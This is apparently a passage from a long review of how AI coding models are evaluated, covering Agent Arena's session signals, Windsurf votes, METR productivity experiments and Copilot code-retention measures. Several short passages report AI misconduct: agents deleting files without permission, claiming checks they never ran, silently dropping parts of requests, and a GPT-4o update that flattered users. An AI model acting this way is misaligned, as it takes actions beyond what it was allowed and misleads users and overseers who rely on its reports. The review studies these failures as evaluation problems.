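| Showing the agent's plan | +5.3% (−0.3 to 10.9) | +3.1% (1.4 to 4.9) |
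| Changing the memory limit | +3.2% (−4.7 to 11.0) | +5.8% (−1.6 to 13.2) |

In the main text, the two differences between models are slightly larger, at 5.86% and 7.83%, and Chen and colleagues conclude that a better model raises satisfaction by 6 to 8%. They don't say what the percentage is a percentage of, but the width of the intervals is consistent with the four-star range between one and five stars. If so, 6 to 8% is about 0.2 to 0.3 stars.

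According to Chen and colleagues, the predictions made the intervals 39.5% narrower on average, with reductions from 5.5% to 65% in the individual tests. That is more than the forest's accuracy can explain. If predictions and real ratings have a correlation of $\rho$, then even with unlimited unrated sessions

$$\frac{\text{new width}}{\text{old width}} \approx \sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

The forest's correlation of 0.29 should narrow the intervals by only about 4%. Narrowing them by 40% would require a correlation of about 0.8. A simpler prediction model in the same study had a correlation of 0.24 and narrowed the intervals by 3 to 6%, roughly as the formula predicts.

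A random forest can almost memorise its training sessions. If Chen and colleagues calculated the intervals from those same sessions, the forest's errors would look too small and the intervals would be too narrow. They measured the 0.29 on held-out sessions, but they don't say whether they did the same for the intervals. This matters for the newer Claude model and the visible plan, whose advantages are statistically significant only when the predictions are included. GPT-5's lower rating is significant with real ratings alone, so it is the most reliable of the four results.

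### GPT-5 against Claude Sonnet 4

GPT-5 was the newer model, and it beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of the seven benchmarks that Chen and colleagues chose for comparison. They sorted the rated sessions into matching kinds of task and found that users preferred Claude on four of the seven:

| Kind of task | GPT-5's lead in user ratings | GPT-5's lead on the benchmark |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fixing automated build and test runs | +24.1 | +28.9 |
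| Fixing issues in a codebase | +7.5 | +1.8 |
| Testing code | +4.0 | +21.8 |
| Administrative tasks | −4.6 | −0.8 |
| Fixing vaguely described issues | −6.1 | +15.8 |
| Research | −7.8 | +14.6 |
| Writing code from scratch | −17.9 | +19.0 |

The abstract describes the two columns as anti-correlated, and the paper gives the coefficient as −0.18 in one place and −0.11 in another, but the correlation calculated from the published numbers is about +0.30. With only seven tasks, the 95% interval runs from −0.58 to 0.86, so the table can't show whether benchmarks predict where GPT-5 does relatively well.

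GPT-5 led by an average of 14 points on the benchmarks but had lower user ratings across all sessions. The contrast was sharpest for writing programs from scratch, which was among the most common tasks. The overall result is better evidence of this disagreement than the results for individual groups, because some groups had as few as 35 ratings. If each model had that many, the margin of error would be about 15 points, and only the first and last values in the ratings column would exceed it.

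In rated sessions, users sent GPT-5 an average of 13.5 messages, compared with 19.2 for Claude, and the agent pushed code in 45% of GPT-5's sessions and 61% of Claude's. Chen and colleagues suggest that people gave up on GPT-5 earlier. But GPT-5's sessions contained fewer signs of misunderstanding (18% against 28%) and of unfinished work (35% against 46%). Another language model identified these signs from the users' messages, so people who stopped writing left fewer of them, and without the star ratings GPT-5 could have looked like the better model.

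GPT-5 ran on its high reasoning setting, so waiting may also have lowered its ratings. The two models cost almost the same per conversation, about $3, but the paper doesn't compare their speed.

Star ratings are only a rough guide to whether the work was useful. Across the study, the correlation between a session's rating and whether the agent pushed code was just 0.12. Most users also contributed only one session, so their ratings reflect early impressions of a model.

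### Agent Arena's randomised sessions

Agent Arena, which Arena (2026) launched on 4 June, applies random assignment on a much larger scale. People give jobs to an agent on Arena's website, where it can run commands, write files and search the web. Each session gets a randomly drawn model. Arena replaced paired votes with five signals from the record of the session:

- Confirmed success: the user's last click on "approve" or "disapprove" for a task.
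- Praise versus complaint: whether the user's messages contain more explicit praise than explicit complaint.
- Steerability: whether the agent fixes a mistake after the user corrects it.
- Bash recovery: how many further attempts the agent needs after one of its commands fails. (Bash is a program for typing commands to a computer.)
- Tool hallucination: whether the agent tries to use a tool that doesn't exist.

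For each signal, Arena estimates how much a model changes the average outcome:

$$\tau_m = \mathbb{E}_Q[Y \mid T = m] - \mathbb{E}_Q[Y]$$

Here $Y$ is the outcome of a session, $T$ is the model that handled it, and $Q$ is a baseline in which every model is equally likely. The first term is the average outcome with model $m$, and the second is the average over all models. Arena calls the difference "net improvement". The headline score is the plain average of a model's results on the five signals.

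Arena doesn't draw all models equally often, so it weights each session by the model's probability of being drawn in the baseline divided by its actual probability. If model A handles half the sessions and succeeds in 80% of them, while B and C handle a quarter each and succeed in 60% and 40%, the plain average is 65%. With a baseline that draws all three equally, A's sessions get a weight of two-thirds and the others four-thirds, which lowers the average to 60%. A's net improvement is therefore 20 percentage points, instead of 15 without the weights.

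A model's score depends on the other models on the list. In June, Arena gave GPT-5.5 on its high setting a net improvement of 10.7%, the highest of 18 entries. By 13 August, its score had fallen to 7.7% in a ranking of 49 models (Arena, 2026). The drop doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 got worse, because several stronger models had joined and raised the average.

### From five signals to a new index

Random assignment makes whole sessions comparable, but two of the original signals measured only what happened after a mistake. Each model's mistakes determined which of its sessions counted, so the comparison was no longer random. Suppose a careful model makes ten mistakes in 100 tasks and fixes seven after a correction, while a careless one makes 40 and fixes 32. The careless model scores higher, 80% against 70%, although it leaves eight mistakes unresolved and the careful model leaves three.

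Arena acknowledged this problem and changed both signals. Since 30 September, steerability has covered every turn that Arena can judge, so a model gets credit for being right the first time. On 12 October, Arena replaced bash recovery with "Bash Reliability", which counts failures per command instead of the attempts needed after a failure. Under the old rules, some correct tests and empty searches had also been counted as errors.

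A language model now decides whether a command failed. This should be more accurate than simple rules, but its mistakes can favour some models. Arena (2026) found that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. The effect may be smaller here, because deciding whether a command worked depends less on taste than choosing between answers.

On 18 November Arena revised the signals again and replaced net improvement with the Agent Arena Index, whose scores look like chess ratings. The scores don't come from battles, so a gap of 100 points can't simply be converted into a win rate, as it can be on a chat leaderboard. The coding version of 22 November covers 69 models and about 1.06 million sessions. Its four listed signals are task completion, praise versus complaint, steerability and bash reliability. It no longer lists tool hallucination.

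### Do the signals add up to usefulness?

A plain average weights all the signals equally. Suppose a model completes 5 percentage points more tasks than average and matches the average on three other signals, but calls non-existent tools in 15 points more tasks. Its average over the five signals is −2, so it ranks below average, even though it may have recovered from each false call within seconds, without the user noticing.

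The choice of signals also affects the top of the November ranking. On task completion, Claude Sonnet 5.5 came first with 1,346 points, eight ahead of Claude Fable 5.2. On the full Coding Index, Fable led Sonnet by 158 points, so its lead must come from the other signals. Someone who mainly wants finished work might choose Sonnet, which costs about a quarter as much per task.

Praise, complaints and approvals also miss faults that the user hasn't noticed. In June, Arena found that when a request had several parts, agents covered all of them 58% of the time, left one incomplete 34% and silently dropped one 8%. In October, it examined 90,000 sessions for a separate Alignment Index and found that some agents had deleted files without permission or claimed to have made checks they hadn't, and a user who believes such a claim may well click "approve".

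Agent Arena collects all its signals during the session, so it still records a success if the programmer approves the payment page today and customers can't use it next week. Arena counted more than 50,000 file downloads in one week, which suggests that many people meant to use the results, but a download doesn't show whether the work lasted.

People also do these tasks on Arena's website instead of in their own tools, and not all of the tasks are work. In one week in June, Arena counted 160,480 tasks in 128,244 sessions. About 26% of the tasks were writing and debugging code, and 7% were casual chat. Other large groups were research, planning, images and documents. According to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), people have been able to connect their GitHub code repositories to Arena since 26 August, and services such as Gmail and Google Drive since 27 October. The programmer could now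 let the agent change her real invoice program, but she would still have to leave her editor to do it, and her next session might use a different model.

### Agent Arena and Windsurf in mid-2026

Six models appear both in Agent Arena's first ranking and in Windsurf's final one:

| Model | Agent Arena, June | Windsurf, final |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | +10.7% (high), +7.5% (no setting given) | 1,022 ± 44 |
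| GPT-5.4 | +8.9% (high) | 1,031 ± 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +8.1% | 1,098 ± 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +1.4% | 937 ± 28 |
| Kimi K2.6 | −0.6% | 1,028 ± 65 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −9.2% | 953 ± 28 |

GPT-5.5 led Agent Arena but came sixth of 13 on Windsurf. Under Arena's rule for rank spreads, its margin of error there would allow any place from second to tenth. But it was clearly behind Claude Opus 4.6, by 76 points with a margin of error of 46.

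Cognition's Windsurf leaderboard puts Claude Opus 4.6 ahead of GPT-5.5, but their order on Agent Arena depends on GPT-5.5's setting. On 13 August, Agent Arena ranked Claude thirteenth and GPT-5.5 seventh on extra-high, ninth on high and fifteenth with no setting given. Cognition lists GPT-5.5 without a setting. If Windsurf used the version that Agent Arena ranked fifteenth, both leaderboards put Claude ahead and differ mainly in the size of the gap.

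The same choice changes the rank correlation between the two leaderboards. It is 0.37 with GPT-5.5 on high and 0.66 with the unlabelled version. With six models, neither figure is distinguishable from zero.

Settings do not as easily explain the order of Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Kimi led by 91 points on Windsurf, with a margin of error of 71, but trailed slightly on Agent Arena. Windsurf's users could vote for whichever agent finished first, while Agent Arena did not run agents side by side. The two also used different agent software and attracted different tasks. The difference between paired votes and single-model scores is therefore only one possible reason for the disagreement.

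### What each design gains and loses

Paired comparisons need fewer attempts because both models face the same task. In the invented example below, two models try the same 100 tasks:

| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---:|
| Both succeed | 65 |
| Only A succeeds | 10 |
| Only B succeeds | 5 |
| Both fail | 20 |

If model A succeeds on 75% of tasks and model B on 70%, an A/B test needs about 1,250 sessions per model, or 2,500 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A paired test needs about 470 battles, or 940 attempts, provided users can tell which attempts succeeded. Tasks that neither model can do affect both equally in the paired test, but in the A/B test one model may happen to get more of them.

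The paired test needs fewer attempts but takes more of each user's time. Someone has to inspect both results in all 470 battles, while the 2,500 people in the A/B test just do their usual work. But if only 5% of users leave a rating, the A/B test needs 50,000 sessions to collect 2,500 ratings. Agent Arena had more than twice that many sessions in a week, but a small company may never reach 50,000. Predicted ratings and automatic signals are therefore attractive despite their weaknesses.

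Paired votes also show only which model is better. An A/B test measures each model's success rate, so a programmer can judge whether either is worth using. Ratings from different months are still hard to compare because users' standards change.

A programmer who sees only one model's payment page may give it five stars even though it charges some customers twice. Seeing a second model's version could expose the fault, but it may also lead her to vote on a difference she would never have noticed in ordinary use, such as tidier spacing. Single-model tests avoid that distraction and let each model work at its normal speed.

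The best design depends partly on the size of the output. On 21 October, Arena brought paired votes back to Agent Mode for images, which people can compare in seconds. For long coding tasks, a single-model test is usually more practical.

Single-model tests can also follow people over time. Unlike in battles, researchers could randomly assign each programmer one model for a month and then record how much of its code her team had to rewrite. But OpenHands and Agent Arena randomly picked a model for each conversation or session, not each person, so their results don't show the effects of using one model for a month.

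## Whether preferred models make people more productive over time

Programmers usually pick a completion, a finished edit or an agent's work before they know whether the code will last. Researchers have to measure preferences and results for the same models to learn whether these choices favour the more useful ones.

### Preference and speed in one experiment

Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The RealHumanEval*, gave 243 people, mostly computer science students, 35 minutes to solve as many short programming tasks as they could in a web-based editor. A control group worked without AI. Everyone else used one model throughout, either for completions or in a chat window beside the code. The models were a smaller and a larger version of Meta's CodeLlama, GPT-3.5 and, for chat only, GPT-4o. Participants were assigned at random, except for the GPT-4o group, which took part later. The models'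 input did not include the task descriptions, so they had to infer the aim from the code or from what the participant wrote.

People without AI took an average of 400 seconds per task. The table compares the other groups' times with that average, combining completions and chat, and includes two indicators of preference.

| Model | Change in time per task | Completions accepted | Chat messages with code copied |
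|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% | 35% |
| CodeLlama, larger | −64 seconds | 5% | 27% |
| CodeLlama, smaller | +10 seconds | 9% | 29% |

GPT-4o saved 60 seconds. Only the saving with GPT-3.5 was statistically significant, and no group completed significantly more tasks than the people without AI.

Mozannar and colleagues conclude that preferences did not follow performance. People accepted 5% of completions from the larger CodeLlama and 9% from the smaller one, although the larger model saved time. Chat users finished tasks 22.8% faster with the larger model (95% interval 2.8% to 38.7%). But the difference in acceptance could be chance (p = 0.19), and so could the difference in copying. The experiment therefore shows that acceptance and copying did not reflect a real difference in speed, but not that people preferred the slower model.

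Comparing GPT-3.5 with the larger CodeLlama is more informative. People accepted GPT-3.5's completions three times as often as CodeLlama's, a difference far too large to be chance, but GPT-3.5 saved only 14 seconds more per task, much less than the gap in acceptance would suggest.

Some of what lowered acceptance had little to do with how fast participants worked. In chat, the larger CodeLlama took about ten seconds to answer, twice as long as the other two models. Several participants complained, but the delay had no significant effect on their results. Where slow models lose votes, as in Windsurf's Arena Mode, users may likewise penalize a delay more than it affects their work. Participants were also three to ten times as likely to accept a completion they had requested as one that appeared automatically.

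The share of accepted completions that stayed in the code matched the speeds better. The software checked whether each accepted completion was still there, unchanged, after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Completions from GPT-3.5 and the larger CodeLlama remained unchanged more often than those from the smaller CodeLlama. With only three models and a one-minute limit, this is only weak evidence that later signals are more informative.

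Mozannar and colleagues collected no paired votes. These might have tracked speed better than acceptance did, because both suggestions appear at the same moment.

### Feeling faster

People can also misjudge their own speed after many hours with a tool. The best-known evidence comes from METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities and effects of AI systems. Its study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The study then randomly allowed or disallowed AI for each task.

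The developers were free to choose their tools, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported their working time, including any changes that reviewers requested. The effect of AI is

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time without AI}} - 1$$

so a negative value means that AI saved time. The raw times give +34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder. After adjusting for the developers' own predictions of difficulty, Becker and colleagues estimate +19%, with a 95% interval from +2% to +39%.

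The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. For a task that takes an hour without AI, they thought they had needed 48 minutes, but on average they needed 71.

Screen recordings show that with AI, the developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

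They also wrote 47% more lines of code, relative to the expected size of the task, when they could use AI. A study that counted lines would have reported a large gain. Earlier field experiments found increases of 14% to 51% in lines of code, saved changes or "pull requests" (proposed changes that a project's maintainers review). Becker and colleagues object that AI can raise all three counts without any more work getting done, for example by making code wordier or splitting one change into several.

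Continued use wasn't a good sign of speed either, since the developers tended to keep using Cursor. Some said working with AI took less effort. That is a real benefit that completion times don't measure, but it means someone can prefer a tool for months without finishing work sooner.

The slowdown applied to experts using early-2025 models in large, familiar codebases. Becker and colleagues caution that AI may well speed up people working on new projects or in unfamiliar code.

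### METR's second experiment

METR started a larger experiment in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reports the results and gives reasons not to rely on them. The data cover more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part before.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
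| 10 of the same developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero. METR nevertheless thinks AI probably sped developers up by early 2026, and that the estimates are too low because many developers no longer wanted to work without it (METR, 2026). Some declined to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

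Leaving tasks out of the experiment can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI saves 20% overall. If she leaves out those four, the experiment will find no saving.

Selection may also have affected the original trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back important or daunting tasks for fear of having to do them without AI.

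Agents also made time harder to measure. Developers often worked on something else while an agent ran, so the minutes they recorded for one task no longer had a clear meaning. Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI.

Other methods produce larger but less certain estimates of the gains. In a METR (2026) survey published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured gains. METR (2026) also had an AI judge estimate how long the tasks in 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, which METR treats as a soft upper limit.

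This evidence compares working with AI to working without it. It doesn't compare models with each other, so it can't show whether the model that wins votes is the one that saves the most time. The 39-point gap in 2025 between AI's believed and measured effect on speed shows that a developer's sincere report of being faster isn't proof of productivity. The gap doesn't prove that votes are wrong, because a developer may overestimate how much every model helps her and still know which of two is better.

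METR has since tried a design that compares models. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. Nobody had to work without AI, which removes the main reason for refusing to take part. A day's work on one assigned task is very different from a month on one's own project, but researchers could compare results like these with votes on the same models.

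### From accepted code to code that stays

Companies that sell coding assistants can track what happens to a suggestion as well as collect votes. GitHub originally judged Copilot mainly by how many suggestions people accepted. GitHub's *Research* (2022) compared usage data with a survey and found that the acceptance rate matched developers' reports of their own productivity better than any other measure did. But acceptances and survey answers both reflect developers' impressions, so the match doesn't show that the acceptance rate tracks how productive they actually are.

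GitHub's *The road to better completions*, published in 2025, explains that optimising for acceptance could favour many short, simple suggestions, so the company began to count "accepted and retained characters" too. Suppose one model offers 100 suggestions of ten characters each, and people accept and keep 40 of them. Another offers 100 suggestions of 60 characters each, and people accept 25 but delete half of that code. The first model has the higher acceptance rate, but it leaves 400 characters in the file, while the second leaves 750.

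GitHub reports that its new completion model raised retained characters by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%, with 35% less delay. But using retained code as a target rewards length. An early version learned to write overlong completions with too many comments, so GitHub added penalties for them.

In practice, a change in acceptance does not always come with a similar change in retention. In *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), Gong, Liggett and colleagues at Microsoft describe replacing two of Copilot's models with one. They randomly assigned users to the old or the new system in experiments lasting from five days to two weeks. One experiment changed only the model, while another also changed how the editor displays suggestions, for instance by not showing an ignored suggestion again in a different form.

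| Measure per user | New model only | New model and editor changes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Suggestions accepted | +2.9% ± 7.5 | +4.4% ± 7.4 |
| Suggestions dismissed | +12.2% ± 12.2 | −10.1% ± 9.9 |
| Characters kept after 30 seconds | −13.3% ± 7.5 | −3.3% ± 5.7 |
| Characters kept after five minutes | −11.6% ± 7.8 | −2.4% ± 6.0 |
| Share of users who accepted a suggestion on at least two days | +2.0% ± 4.0 | +2.9% ± 2.5 |

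With the new model alone, people accepted about as many suggestions as before and were just as likely to come back on another day, but they kept 12% to 13% less of its code. A test that measured only acceptance and return use would have missed this drop.

Retained characters per accepted suggestion fell by about 14% after five minutes, but this doesn't prove that the new model wrote worse code. Either the suggestions were shorter or people deleted more of them. The loss was already there after 30 seconds and didn't grow, so it probably didn't come from people gradually becoming dissatisfied with the code. With the editor changes, the loss was small enough to be due to chance, and Microsoft released that version.

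The return-use measure is also weak. Copilot is already in the editor, so people can accept suggestions on two days without deciding to come back to it. They also may not notice a modest change. In an internal test of the new system, Microsoft asked about 200 people to answer a survey. Of the 25 who did, 22 saw no difference in quality after a week.

Five minutes is also early to judge code. *Smart Paste* (2025) describes a Google feature that adjusts code after a programmer pastes it. Half an hour later, 58% of the characters the feature added were still in the file, compared with 54% for Google's ordinary code completion. So nearly half of the accepted completion text was gone by then. Some of it had probably been useful anyway, since correcting a line can be quicker than writing it. But an arena that counts every accepted suggestion as a full win gives code that someone deletes at once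 the same credit as code that stays for years.

### Code after weeks and months

Researchers can follow code for longer in public repositories. *Will It Survive?* (2026) traces 648,959 lines from 2,794 accepted pull requests in 215 open-source projects and compares AI agents' code with human code in the same projects. It was a response to industry reports that developers soon rewrite AI-assisted code.

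The study found no sign that agents' code was changed sooner than human code. With every pull request weighted equally, the hazard ratio was 0.83 (95% interval 0.75 to 0.93), so at any given time an unmodified line from an agent was about 17% less likely to be the next to change than one from a human. The average pull request added 232 lines, but the weighting matters because if every line counts equally, a pull request with 5,000 lines has 100 times the influence of one with 50. The result also depended on the agent and on when the code was merged. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), by the same researchers, examines how such measurement choices determine the result.

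Differences between agents suggest that code survival could help rank models, but these data don't allow a fair comparison. The agents weren't assigned at random, so one may have received easier jobs or less active projects. The study also includes only code that maintainers accepted, which leaves out an agent's worst work. Faulty code can also survive because nobody looks at it.

In November 2024, Arena said it was working on new measures of usefulness for Copilot Arena, such as code persistence, but the ranking that Chi and colleagues published three months later still used votes. Windsurf's final leaderboard also uses votes, Agent Arena's signals cover only a single session, and most OpenHands users contributed only one session.

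Combining paired votes with data on whether people keep the code takes care, because only the winning suggestion enters the file. Suppose model A wins 60 of 100 battles and people keep 42 of its suggestions, while model B wins 40 and people keep 30. B has the higher survival rate, 75% against 70%, but perhaps only because people chose it when the gap in the code was easy to fill. Counting kept suggestions per battle puts A ahead, 42 to 30, and avoids rewarding a model for being chosen rarely. This count still doesn't show whether people would have kept the rejected code.

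### When live approval misleads

Users' approval can be an unreliable guide to later benefit, even when it is measured inside a product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users too much. The update had done well in live tests before its release. Those tests involved real people and real questions, but people can approve of a pleasant answer immediately, while any harm comes later. Someone told that a weak business plan is brilliant may rate the answer highly and lose money months later.

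Flattery is less of a danger in code completion, which involves little conversation. It could matter more for agents, because they report on their own work and, as Arena found, sometimes say they did checks that they never did.

### Suggestions, chat and the choice of tool

A model's usefulness also depends on how people work with it. Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues (2026), in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment*, followed 22 developers at the software company SAP for four days. On the first and last days, the developers completed set tasks such as coding, debugging, writing tests and brainstorming, and could use Copilot's suggestions, its chat or both. In between, they did their normal work and logged a total of 445 tasks in diaries.

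During the set tasks, 14 of 20 developers used suggestions more than chat. Preferences varied with the type and difficulty of the task. Suggestions appear quickly and draw on the code near the cursor, which suits someone who already knows what to write. Chat can take in several files and explain its answers. Before the study, the developers rated AI most helpful for monotonous work, and their most common complaint was inaccuracy on complex problems.

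Copilot's suggestions and its chat each made the set tasks quicker and less demanding, but the benefit shrank when developers used both within one task. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues suggest choosing one according to the task. However, the developers chose which to use, so combining them may not have caused the smaller benefit. Someone may open the chat because the suggestions aren't working and the task is already going badly. Randomly assigning suggestions, chat or both to each task would show whether combining them reduces the benefit.

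In Mozannar and colleagues' experiment, preference again didn't match performance. Participants rated chat as significantly more helpful than completions, although the two groups performed about equally well with the same type of model. Programmers' preference for chat therefore doesn't show that it saves them more time. A leaderboard based only on votes on completions also can't show which model they should use in chat.

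### A study that could answer the question

The best models for testing whether votes predict sustained usefulness would be pairs that chat votes and in-workflow votes rank in opposite orders. For example, GPT-4o-mini ranked above GPT-4o in chat votes on code in 2024 but below it in Copilot Arena. If programmers had each used one of these two models for two months, their results could have shown which ranking better predicted sustained usefulness. A new study would need pairs of current models on which the two rankings disagree.

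For the first four weeks, all the programmers would use the same ordinary assistant, and their editor would occasionally offer a battle between the two unnamed test models. These weeks would provide the in-workflow votes and a record of each programmer's normal pace. The software would then randomly assign each programmer one of the two models for eight weeks, again unnamed, with the same editor, prompts and tools. A final week of battles would show whether experience had changed anyone's preference. Comparing the two groups' votes from that week would show how far people favour the model they are used to.

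The amount of work each person finishes in a week is now a better measure than time per task, because people do other work while an agent runs. A colleague who doesn't know which model the programmer has would estimate the size of each task in advance, so that wordier code or smaller pull requests don't count as more work. For three months afterwards, the team would log the hours that the programmer or anyone else spends repairing or rewriting that work. The invented results below are monthly averages per programmer.

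| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Battles won | 58% | 42% |
| Work finished, in estimated hours | 150 | 144 |
| Later repairs, in hours | 16 | 6 |
| Work finished minus repairs | 134 | 138 |

Model A wins the vote, and people get more done with it during the month, but Model B is more useful once the hours spent on repairs are counted. If the two models' repair hours were swapped, A would be more useful, matching the vote.

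The number of programmers depends mostly on how much they differ from one another. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of people's output and $d$ is the difference to detect on the same scale, an 80% chance of detecting it takes

$$n \approx \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

people per model. Assuming that $\sigma$ is 0.3, a 10% difference ($d \approx 0.105$) takes about 130 people per model. The first four weeks can reduce this. If a person's output then has a correlation of 0.7 with their output later, adjusting for it cuts the number by half, to about 65 per model or 130 per pair.

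One pair of models would not be enough, since either kind of vote has an even chance of picking the more useful model by luck. If in-workflow votes picked the more useful model in six out of six pairs, luck alone would produce a result that one-sided only about 3% of the time (in a two-sided test). Six pairs would take around 780 programmers, about half the number who voted in Copilot Arena's first three months. But they would have to stay in the study for three months, and their employers would have to let the researchers follow the code.

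Some programmers would leave the study, especially if they were assigned a weak model and heard about a better one. The researchers should keep collecting those people's results, because dropping them would make the weak model look better than it was. New models would also appear before the study ended, so its results would be less useful for choosing a model to buy than for deciding whether to trust votes on later models. If voters clearly preferred one model in a pair but the finished work did not measurably differ between the two, their preference would have been about something other than productivity, such as comfort or style.
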